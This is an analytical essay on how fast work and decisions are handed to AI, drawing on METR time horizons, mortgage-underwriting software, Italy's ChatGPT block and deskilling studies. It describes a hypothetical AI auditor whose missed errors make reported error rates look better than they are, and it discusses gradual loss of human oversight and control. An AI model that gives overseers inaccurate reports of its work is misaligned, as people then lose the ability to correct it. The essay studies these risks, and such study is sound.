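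According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), AI's time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a slightly slower rate, about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold a year before 2024. The longest route on which steamships could compete doubled about every eight years between 1855 and 1895. Miles and hours of work are different units, but both measure how far a new technology can reach, and AI's reach has doubled roughly thirty times as often.

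The horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR uses. Its January 2026 table listed OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 minutes, while the explanatory notes on its main page list about 137 minutes for the same model, probably from an earlier set of tasks. A correction in March then cut recent values by up to 20%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the fastest part of the trend has reached the limit of what these tasks can measure.

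The tasks also differ from most office work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR compares the AI system with someone new to the project, not with an experienced employee. It finds that the system's performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

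Even a reliable horizon would not show how much work AI could take over. Suppose that tasks lasted from one minute to one year, and that each doubling of length within that range accounted for the same number of working hours. The range contains about 17 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of all work within reach. Exponential growth in the horizon would then raise the share of work that AI could do by only the same amount each year. If the horizon grew tenfold a year, that share would still rise by about 20 percentage points annually. The share of American working hours in which people actually use AI has been rising by little more than one percentage point a year.

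Falling prices also make more kinds of work worth delegating, but someone still has to spend time checking the results. If a clerk needs as long to check a settlement as to write one, the office saves nothing even when computing is free. Cheaper computing therefore matters most for tasks that are hard to do but quick to check.

### A ceiling that moves

Economists have long disagreed about why adoption is slow. As David describes it, Edwin Mansfield's early studies assumed a finished technology and a fixed group of potential users, who adopted slowly because information spread slowly. In later models, a new technology is at first profitable for only some firms, even if everyone knows all about it. It becomes profitable for more firms as it improves, which produces what David calls a "moving equilibrium".

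A small change to the logistic equation combines the two causes:

dx/dt = b·x·(K(t) − x)

Here x is the share of work in which people use the technology, K(t) is the share in which it would be useful at time t, and b measures how readily people adopt it. If K is always 1, this is the ordinary logistic equation. If K is lower, x rises towards K and levels off until the technology improves. Steamships followed this pattern geographically, since they could not take the Calcutta trade until better engines and the canal made that route profitable.

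Suppose that K rises by eight percentage points a year. If people adopt readily, x stays just below K, and the pace of adoption matches the pace of improvement. If they adopt slowly, the gap between K and x widens, and the pace of adoption depends mainly on people's habits and institutions.

The data on working hours fit either case. AI's share of hours has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.25 a year. In the model this rate equals b·(K − x), so a large b with a small gap (K − x) gives the same growth rate as a small b with a large gap. The table shows one example of each, starting from AI's 6.3% share of hours in the second quarter of 2026.

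| | Adoption keeps up | Adoption lags |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed b | 10 | 0.7 |
| Share of hours in which AI would be useful now (K) | 9% | 40% |
| Share using AI in five years if K stays the same | 9% | 17% |
| Share using AI in five years if K rises by 40 points | 47% | 31% |

If AI stops improving, adoption that has kept up with the technology soon stops growing too, but where adoption has lagged, the share of hours nearly triples in five years because people are still learning to use what already exists.

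Current data fit the lagging case better. People used Claude for only about three in ten of the tasks that human raters considered exposed to AI. Such ratings may be too generous, so comparing people who do the same task is a better test. If AI's ability were the main limit, nearly everyone would use it for the tasks it does well and almost nobody would use it for the others. But in the survey of workers' tasks, many people did not use AI for tasks that others used it for.

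The strongest objection is that people with the same job title may do different work. One claims clerk may handle broken windscreens while another handles disputed injuries. AI might be useful only to the first, in which case the survey would show 50% adoption even without any lag. This probably explains part of the gap, but it does not easily explain why experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, unless people with suitable work also started earlier.

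If adoption is lagging, a forecaster should not convert METR's doubling times directly into a forecast of delegation. A sudden jump in ability would make use grow faster but would not raise use itself by the same amount. On the figures in the table, an overnight rise in K from 40% to 60% would increase the annual growth in AI's share of hours from about 1.5 points to 2.4. That would matter a great deal over a decade but might be hard to see in the next quarterly survey.

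However, b may not stay constant. A system that needs less instruction and makes fewer mistakes is easier to adopt and more widely useful. If better models raise both b and K, forecasts based on past adoption data will underestimate future growth, and a lagging industry could begin to keep up.

### When use improves the technology

So far K has risen regardless of how many people use AI. But customers' payments can finance new models, and their complaints can reveal mistakes for developers to correct. Both kinds of feedback predate AI. Steamships' success on the Bombay route gave owners a reason to install better engines, and Gross notes that the Farmall encouraged the invention of more implements for tractors to pull. If adoption lags, this feedback is slow, because better models take years to produce many more hours of use.

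AI could also improve itself more directly by doing AI research. Unlike a steamship, which cannot design an engine, an AI system can write the code for an experiment and analyse the results. The companies that build AI can use it in their own laboratories immediately, so K could rise quickly even if insurance offices, hospitals and the rest of society hardly changed their habits.

Baily and colleagues offer some support for this possibility. They class generative AI as an "invention of a method of invention", like the microscope, because it makes research more efficient. Their evidence includes patents, companies' earnings calls and the questions people ask AI systems. It shows that AI helps with many kinds of research, but not that progress in AI is self-reinforcing.

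The doubling time of METR's time horizons has roughly halved since 2024, just as AI systems became useful to programmers. That timing looks like more direct evidence, but *METR Time Horizons* attributes the present rate to developers' rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of all computing and can no longer grow so much faster than the total.

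If feedback were strong enough for each improvement to make the next one come sooner, the doubling time would keep shrinking and the horizon would follow a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date. METR compared such a curve with an exponential for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. The later acceleration weakens that result, but it was a single change of pace, and a hyperbola requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

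Evidence from inside an AI company is more relevant. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace attributable to AI. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in showing that its product speeds up research, so this finding deserves some weight. But it rules out only a large effect, and AI could do much of the work without doubling the pace. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it m times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

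1 / (1 − a + a/m)

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall pace, as on the corn farm. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the pace would only double, because people would still take as long as before to do the rest.

By the same formula, the effect could grow suddenly. If AI's share of the work rose from 50% to 90% at the same tenfold speed, research would go from 1.8 times to 5.3 times its original pace. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in ability. They propose that governments reconsider their longer forecasts if AI automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that laboratories may be reluctant to share the necessary figures because they fear how competitors and regulators would react.

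## Does handing over decisions differ from handing over production?

An AI system that runs experiments for a laboratory also makes choices about them, such as which result to pursue and which to drop, and a system that settles claims in the insurance office decides who gets paid. Organisations moved decisions from one party to another long before AI, although many people see the handover of decisions as the main difference between AI and the tractor. Economists have a theory of how decisions can move even when nobody changes the official rules.

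### Signing without checking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a manager has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. Either, both or neither may find out what the possible projects would bring. If the manager finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority over the decision, although she still has the right to overrule him.

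Let E be the probability that the manager is informed, e the probability that the subordinate is, and B the value to her of her best project. Let α be the fraction of that value she can expect from the project he prefers. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, her expected gain is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The first term covers the decisions she makes herself, and the second covers those she only signs. The subordinate therefore has real authority over a share (1 − E)·e of decisions.

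Suppose an AI system takes the subordinate's place in the insurance office, where the manager must approve every settlement and has time to investigate 40 claims a week. With 50 claims a week, E is 0.8. If the system makes a recommendation on 95% of claims, it really decides 0.2 × 0.95, or 19% of them. If the office grows to 500 claims a week, E falls to 0.08 and the system really decides 87%. The manager signs every settlement in both cases, so the signatures would not reveal the change.

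Overload is only one way to lose real authority. Aghion and Tirole also mention urgency, as when thesis examiners don't get involved until the thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it. Trust has the same effect. In their model, the manager keeps investigating until the extra effort outweighs the benefit of being slightly better informed. That benefit is (1 − αe)·B, where e is the chance that her subordinate finds a project, B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she gets from the subordinate's project. If he finds a project half the time and it is worth half as much to her as her favourite, 1 − αe is 0.75. If he finds one 95% of the time and it is worth 90% as much, 1 − αe is 0.145. The better subordinate reduces the benefit of checking by about four-fifths, so a sensible manager checks less.

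Losing real authority does not necessarily hurt her. When α is high, she gets nearly what she would have chosen, with much less effort. But she may be wrong about α, and the less she checks, the less evidence she has about it. She could estimate α by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims, although this would miss mistakes that investigation cannot reveal.

Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm may give a subordinate formal authority because he will look harder for good projects if nobody can overrule him, or because it makes the job more attractive. An AI system doesn't need either inducement, so organisations have less reason to give formal authority to AI than to an employee. Overload and trust can still shift real authority to it. If they do, official rules about who decides will be a poor guide to how much people have delegated.

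### How replacement could weaken correction

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend a similar concern from single organisations to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought.
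3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers have little power over an employer who can replace them, and people without wages have less to spend.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one domain spreads to others, because companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion.
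6. If these losses continue together, people could become unable to influence outcomes or even to secure what they need to live.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent for a government that depends less on its citizens is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. They suggest that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its people.

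The worry about AI replacing people differs from an ordinary worry about lost jobs because each replacement weakens the pressure that might have stopped the next one. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could move to a factory that needed his labour. If employers no longer needed people anywhere, workers could not put pressure on them by withholding labour. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms with strict human oversight would lose business to firms without it, and that remedies may only move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic power over them while they lose economic power over the state.

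The historical evidence for the second step is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a windfall that makes the state less dependent on taxes. Slave economies depended on enslaved people, who had almost no say in them. Being needed therefore doesn't guarantee influence, and it isn't the only source of it. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that could do without its citizens' work.

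The problem may remain even if engineers build AI systems that do what their users want. In the office example, such a system would bring α close to 1, but α measures agreement between the system and the manager, and the manager may be under pressure to do things that harm her customers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that every system might follow its instructions while society drifts away from what people want.

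Narayanan and Kapoor, in the essay discussed earlier, doubt that competition will push firms to give up control. They argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. People can control it without approving every output, for instance by auditing results, monitoring for unusual behaviour or limiting what a system can access. This objection is convincing where the firm pays for its own mistakes but weaker where somebody else does, as when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and saves money unless the customer appeals.

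### Advice on what to delegate next

An AI system can take part in decisions about its own use. A manager may ask it which tasks to automate next, have it write the software that connects another department, and then rely on it to report how well the new arrangement works. A farmer could use the money earned with one tractor to buy a second, but the tractor had no part in that decision.

The reports matter most, because people would use them to decide when to stop handing over decisions. Suppose the insurance office hands over another category of claims whenever the reported error rate is below 2%, and the true rate is 3%. If clerks audit the settlements accurately, the handover stops. If a second AI system does the audit and misses half of the errors, perhaps because it misreads policies in the same way as the first, the reported rate is 1.5% and the handover continues, even if neither system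 is seeking more authority.

People with an interest in a technology have always given advice about it. Computer departments recommended more computers, and consultants recommend more consulting. With AI, though, an organisation could take advice, install a system and audit it without anyone examining the evidence. It can choose to prevent this by keeping a few experienced clerks to audit claims independently. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition makes those clerks look like an unnecessary expense.

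### Software that approved mortgages

American mortgage lending offers a closer precedent than the tractor, because in the 1990s lenders began to let software make decisions. According to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen's *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, underwriters, the people who judge whether a loan is safe, had until then applied fixed limits, such as the largest share of income that could go on debt payments, and used their own judgement in marginal cases. The first programs, then known as artificial intelligence, copied expert underwriters. By 1995 the industry seriously questioned their accuracy, because the programmers had reproduced human judgement without much thought about whether it was any good. The systems that succeeded used statistics on past loans to predict which borrowers would default.

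The two most important systems came from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector in 1995 and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. A lender typed in an application's details, and Loan Prospector usually returned one of two answers. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that the lender's own staff had to examine the application, and they could still find it eligible. Freddie Mac said in American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* that most applications were accepted.

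Freddie Mac had good evidence that its statistical method judged loans better than people did. Foote and colleagues describe a test on about 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought and later found to be outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them in a few hours with a one-page statistical worksheet, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half the loans, but they often disagreed about which ones. Over the first three years of the loans, the foreclosure rate was almost three times as high among those the worksheet classed as too risky as among the rest. The loans the underwriters rejected performed almost the same as those they approved. However, Freddie Mac was testing its own method. Every loan had also already satisfied the original lender, so the test shows only that underwriters could not rank this group of loans, not that they could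 not judge applicants in general.

### How fast the mortgage software spread

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, collected figures from the companies' annual reports. The share of Fannie Mae's purchases that went through Desktop Underwriter rose from 9% in 1997 to 56% in 2000. In the logistic equation, that rise gives a b of about 0.85, which would take the share from 10% to 90% in just over five years. The share would have reached 87% in 2002 at that rate, but it was actually 60%.

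Part of the gap arose because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac let some large lenders use other automated systems. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), which includes lenders' own systems, estimates that about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through automated underwriting by 2002. Even so, a forecast based on the early curve would have been badly wrong within two years. The number of automated applications grew far more than their share. According to National Mortgage News' *freddie lp hits 25mm mark*, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector evaluated about 38,000 loans in 1995 and 8.2 million in 2002.

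The software took about six years to spread from release to plateau, much faster than the tractor but not immediate. Each mortgage application was a new decision, so lenders had no old equipment to wear out. But they had to pay for approvals, which cost about $400 each from Loan Prospector in late 1995. They also had to train staff and connect the software to their other systems, and neither company accepted the other's approvals. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that use rose sharply in 1998, when falling interest rates led many homeowners to refinance and lenders would otherwise have needed to hire many more underwriters. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, overload helped lead lenders to delegate decisions.

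### The same work, or different decisions?

The two mortgage systems allow an unusually direct comparison of handing over production and handing over decisions. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, while Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start. Lenders chose between them largely according to which company already bought their loans, so their choice probably had little to do with their borrowers.

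Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first users of each system between 1992 and 1996. Both groups processed successful applications slightly faster than similar lenders without the software, by 3.6 days with Loan Prospector and 3.0 days with Desktop Underwriter. But only Loan Prospector's new rules changed how much people could borrow. Its users increased their share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income by about two percentage points relative to Desktop Underwriter's users, from an average of 22%. The increase was about five points among loans that the new rules could affect, and close to zero among loans that also had to meet other standards.

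The new rules also affected house prices. In areas where early users of Loan Prospector had a market share one standard deviation above average, prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that Foote and colleagues, who had concluded that underwriting technology did not materially affect prices, wrongly assumed that lenders adopted it immediately. Prices in different counties also began to move together more closely where lenders relied on the same system. A change to a shared system reached many lenders at once, whereas the mistakes of thousands of underwriters making their own judgements had partly cancelled out.

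*Desktop Underwriter* reports that by 1997 Fannie Mae's system combined rules of thumb with statistics, and its decisions had become more like those of its rival. The handover began as faster processing, but within about two years it had also changed lending standards, without lenders having to change systems.

### Where the lenders' discretion went

News 12, a regional American broadcaster, describes the result in terms close to Aghion and Tirole's, saying that lending officers officially decide on mortgages but in reality software does. Lenders could still approve a loan that the software did not accept, but unless they could sell it, they would bear the losses if the borrower stopped paying. Some lenders put every application through the software and used their own judgement only on those it did not accept.

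Lenders also could not see the formula behind the decisions. They could see, for example, that Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers whose debt payments took up 72% of their income, when manual guidelines usually set the limit at 36%. After complaints, the companies published limited information in 2000, and Freddie Mac listed 14 factors that its system considered.

Credit Slips points out that a single serious weakness often ruled out an applicant under the manual underwriting rules, whereas the automated systems let strengths make up for it. Many low-income borrowers gained from this. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, lenders lost control to an agent whose choices were often better than their own, at least as predictions of default.

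But much of the lost discretion passed to other people. Freddie Mac's staff decided how much risk the model should accept, and they let it accept more as they came to trust it. Foote and colleagues report that the 1995 version would have accepted 44.8% of the loans in Freddie Mac's test, and the 2000 version more than 87%. A few specialists in one company could therefore change lending across the country.

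This case supports Aghion and Tirole more than it supports Kulveit and colleagues. It confirms that real authority can move while formal authority stays in place. It cannot show whether correction weakens when institutions no longer need people, because the mortgage market still depended on human borrowers, taxpayers and staff. The system also answered only one question and could not suggest that a bank automate other decisions, such as hiring. Within a few years, defaults showed whether its answers were right.

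### Machines that moved authority

Historians of technology have long argued that physical machines also change who is in charge. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner retells how Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed costly moulding machines in the 1880s that unskilled men could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then, however, it had got rid of the skilled moulders and destroyed their union, which moved power from workers to owners.

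David Noble made a similar case about machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate metal cutting. A machine could record a skilled machinist's movements as he made one part, then play them back. Or a programmer in an office could write the instructions, a method called numerical control. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. But it could also make complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand, so the preference for it isn't clear evidence of that motive. Noble also found that machinists often had to step in when the instructions were wrong.

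These examples show that earlier machines changed decisions as well as production, so AI is not different in that respect. They also suggest that it is more useful to ask who ends up with the authority. It went to the owner in the reaper factory, to the programmer and his managers in the machine shop, and to the staff of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae in mortgage lending. If an insurance company uses AI to apply rules written at its head office, the result will be much the same, and the historical cases will be a good guide.

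AI differs from these cases when it makes decisions that its instructions don't cover and that nobody reviews afterwards. A programmed machine tool could not do this. A statistical lending model did it to a small extent, because no person chose how it would treat each combination of debts and savings. A language model does it constantly, because people use it to handle requests that nobody has written rules for. The size of this difference depends on how much people review, which varies between offices.

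### How much people delegate now

Data on AI use reveal much more about how often people hand over work than about how often they hand over decisions. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automation, in which Claude mainly completes a task, and augmentation, in which the user works on it with Claude or learns from it. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first edition of the company's index found 43% automation and 57% augmentation. In August 2025 automation reached 49%, exceeding augmentation for the first time.

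Some of that increase may come from Anthropic's switch to a newer Claude model for sorting the conversations. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations again with the older model, automation fell to 45%, although the rise in complete tasks delegated remained significant. The increase also did not last. In the January 2026 edition, automation was at 45% and augmentation at 52%. Appel and colleagues also found in that edition that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer, which gives users a good reason to stay involved.

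A person can delegate a complete task and still keep the decision, for example by reading a finished letter before sending it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much authority people hand over, because it covers Claude Code, a programming agent that can edit files and run commands. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

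Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without permission, and the manager steps in afterwards if the harm is greater than the cost of reversing the decision. The programmers seem to have exchanged one form of control for another, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control a system without approving every action. However, an interruption shows that a user noticed something, but not how many mistakes users missed. Programmers can also test their results more easily than most people can.

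AI companies have probably gone furthest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Like the manager with 500 claims, Anthropic must either let code wait for a reviewer or have reviewers look at each piece less carefully.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Two versions of Claude differed by four percentage points when sorting conversations, and a difference of that size would not explain this rise. But a model could consistently overrate Claude's part in a project, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in an impressive result. Outside researchers could check for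 overrating by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's answers.

The figure is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace. Under the bottleneck formula, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed. Real authority could therefore shift substantially before the pace of research changed noticeably.

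### When people overrule the system

People do not always follow good advice from a machine. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015), people who had seen a statistical forecast make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had also seen that the human was less accurate. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overruled the results of a job test hired people who, on average, left sooner. These managers kept real authority over hiring, but their firms would probably have done better if they had not.

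Evidence on American judges is more relevant to a whole institution. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a statistical risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The requirement changed how judges set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their previous habits.

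Mortgage lenders had more reason than judges to follow a statistical system. A lender who followed Loan Prospector gained a guaranteed buyer for the loan and saved the cost of an underwriter. A judge who followed the risk score gained little, and could face public blame if a released defendant committed a serious crime. This comparison suggests that people hand authority to a system when they benefit from deferring to it and somebody else bears the risk. In the insurance office, much would depend on whether clerks have to justify overruling the system, and whether they ever have to justify agreeing with it.

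## Is delegation to AI easier to undo than a physical replacement?

A clerk who overrules one settlement reverses only that decision. If the insurance office finds out after two years that its AI system has been refusing valid claims, the manager may want to give the whole job back to people. If she can do that in a week, the damage is limited to two years of bad decisions. If the people who knew how to settle claims have left, the bad decisions may continue for much longer, and a warning in the first year would have been far more useful. Failing to notice a handover is therefore less dangerous when the handover has no hysteresis, meaning that it reverses when conditions reverse.

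Delegating work to software looks easy to undo. An office can end a subscription within months, and it doesn't have to scrap anything when it starts one. It keeps its computers, building and old claims records, and it can run the old procedure beside the new one for as long as it likes. By contrast, a farmer who had sold his horses had to find new ones before he could go back to working with them.

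But the office may have changed much more than its subscription. Some clerks leave and others lose practice. The office promises customers an answer within the hour, which clerks cannot give, or signs contracts to handle ten times as many claims as before. Eventually there may be nobody left who can tell whether the settlements are right, and a manager who cannot see the mistakes has no reason to return the work to clerks.

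### The cost of going back

Suppose a claim costs w to settle with clerks and c with the AI system, including the cost of the system's mistakes. The office settles n claims a year. Setting up the system costs S, and going back to clerks costs R, which covers recruitment, training and new procedures. If the manager makes a change only when it pays for itself within a year, she delegates when

c < w − S/n

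and goes back when

c > w + R/n

Suppose an office handles 50,000 claims a year, clerks cost $12 a claim (w), switching to AI costs $100,000 (S), and switching back costs $300,000 (R). The manager delegates when the AI system costs less than $10 a claim, but goes back only when it costs more than $18. Between those figures, the office keeps doing what it did before. At $15, an office that has never delegated uses clerks, while one that delegated when the cost was $9 still uses AI. If S and R were both zero, the office would always use whichever was cheaper, and there would be no hysteresis.

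R can also grow over time. If the experienced clerks leave and R rises to $900,000, the manager will not go back to clerks until the system costs more than $30 a claim. The AI might handle 100% of claims the whole time, so a record of its use would not show that going back had become harder.

R also depends on what other offices do. One insurer can hire clerks from its rivals, but if every insurer has delegated, they will all compete for the same few clerks. If a single firm can easily go back to using clerks, that is therefore weak evidence that a whole industry could.

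### What disappeared along with the horses

Returning to farm horses was easier for one farmer than for a whole country. In the mid-1920s, a farmer who regretted buying a tractor could still buy a grown horse cheaply, but breeders were already raising fewer. A mare carries a foal for about eleven months, and the foal needs roughly three years to grow before it can do heavy work. If breeders had decided in 1931 to raise more horses, the extra ones would not have been ready until about 1935.

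Replacing the breeding stock and the craftsmen would have been the slowest part of a return to horses. A field that had once grown oats could grow them again the next season, but harness making would have been harder to restore once the makers had retired without training apprentices.

An office that stops hiring trainees loses its future experts in a similar way. For a year or two, it can probably rehire the clerks it dismissed, perhaps at lower wages. Later they will have retired or changed occupation, and their replacements will need years of practice. Delegation to AI is therefore easier to undo than the switch to tractors in terms of equipment, but not necessarily in terms of people. It may be harder to undo in one respect, because only a trained person can tell whether a disputed claim has been settled correctly, whereas anyone can see whether a field has been ploughed.

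### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The best-known sudden removal of an AI system came at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

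That figure is only for the chance that a user with a listed employer or other organisation would publish a new version of a program on a given day. This chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without a listed organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which dropped the 50% claim. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the block and the four after it. It found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems listed for their projects. In the first two working days after the block, less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something, possibly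 because they had been losing time to wrong answers that they could not recognise. This effect then shrank.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole of Italy's block of ChatGPT. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The weekly estimates show no steady adaptation. Compared with just before the block, output was 8% lower in the first week, less than 1% lower in the third, and 7% lower in the fourth.

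Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users became 15.2% less productive, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found a brief improvement among the newer half. The studies used different measures and periods, so both results could be right. Bonabi and colleagues also write that the novices had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, but in their estimates no group differed significantly from its earlier level.

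Workarounds make all these results harder to interpret. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians immediately began searching more for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's country, and using Tor, a network that hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, also remained available. To check whether workarounds had affected their results, Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first week alone, assuming that few people had found a way round the block by then. But searches for virtual private networks jumped in the first days, which makes that assumption doubtful.

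The recovery in output that Bonabi and colleagues found came after ChatGPT returned, so it shows that people worked as before once they had the tool back. If output had recovered during the block without workarounds, that would have been good evidence that programmers could still manage on their own. The fall and recovery together are evidence of short-run dependence, but they do not show that the stable state in which people do the work themselves has been lost. To show that, researchers would have to find people still relying on AI after their original reasons for using it had gone.

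ChatGPT was also only four months old when the block began, so few employers can have dismissed staff or rebuilt their procedures around it. The Italian programmers could still work the old way, like farmers who had bought a tractor but kept their horses.

### When the service fails

More recent outages affected people who had used AI for longer. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of transactions. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. It was down by a third again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use traded as usual, because they must act within milliseconds and cannot wait the several seconds a language model takes to answer.

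These traders seem to depend on AI to write their software but not to run it. An insurance office could be in the same position if an AI system had written its program of fixed rules for settling claims. The program would keep working through an AI outage, and the office might conclude that it could do without AI. It would learn that it couldn't when the rules needed changing and nobody on the staff understood the program. A harmless outage therefore doesn't prove that people could take the work back.

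Some traders seem to use AI while the market is open. SMU, a university in Singapore, says that its professor Cheng Qiang and his colleagues found about 6% less trading on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, though another SMU article gives the drop as roughly 10%. Investors may simply have waited for the service to return, which they could not do if it were withdrawn permanently.

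*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, adapted when asked to work without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or gave them up. Others accepted lower standards, such as sending emails in imperfect English. Several turned to colleagues or friends, and two found that help better than the chatbot's. Participants also said they understood their own work more clearly.

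Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs of reorganised work rather than lost skill. This interpretation fits the postponed tasks but is less convincing for the programmer who said he could not catch a bug. All ten participants said using language models had impeded their skills. One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. People who cannot manage without AI are unlikely to volunteer for this kind of experiment, so the study probably understates the problem.

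### Do unaided skills fade?

Medical records can sometimes show whether a person has become worse at a task, which diaries can't. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the system before and after its introduction. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

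A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system, and they had no comparison group that never used it. The fall may therefore be due to differences between the patients in the two periods, or to something else that changed at the centres.

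A later trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar system. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
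| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI and returned to roughly their earlier level without it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. If AI had damaged their skill as much as the Polish estimate implies, the trial would probably have detected it, though it could have missed a smaller loss. The system didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

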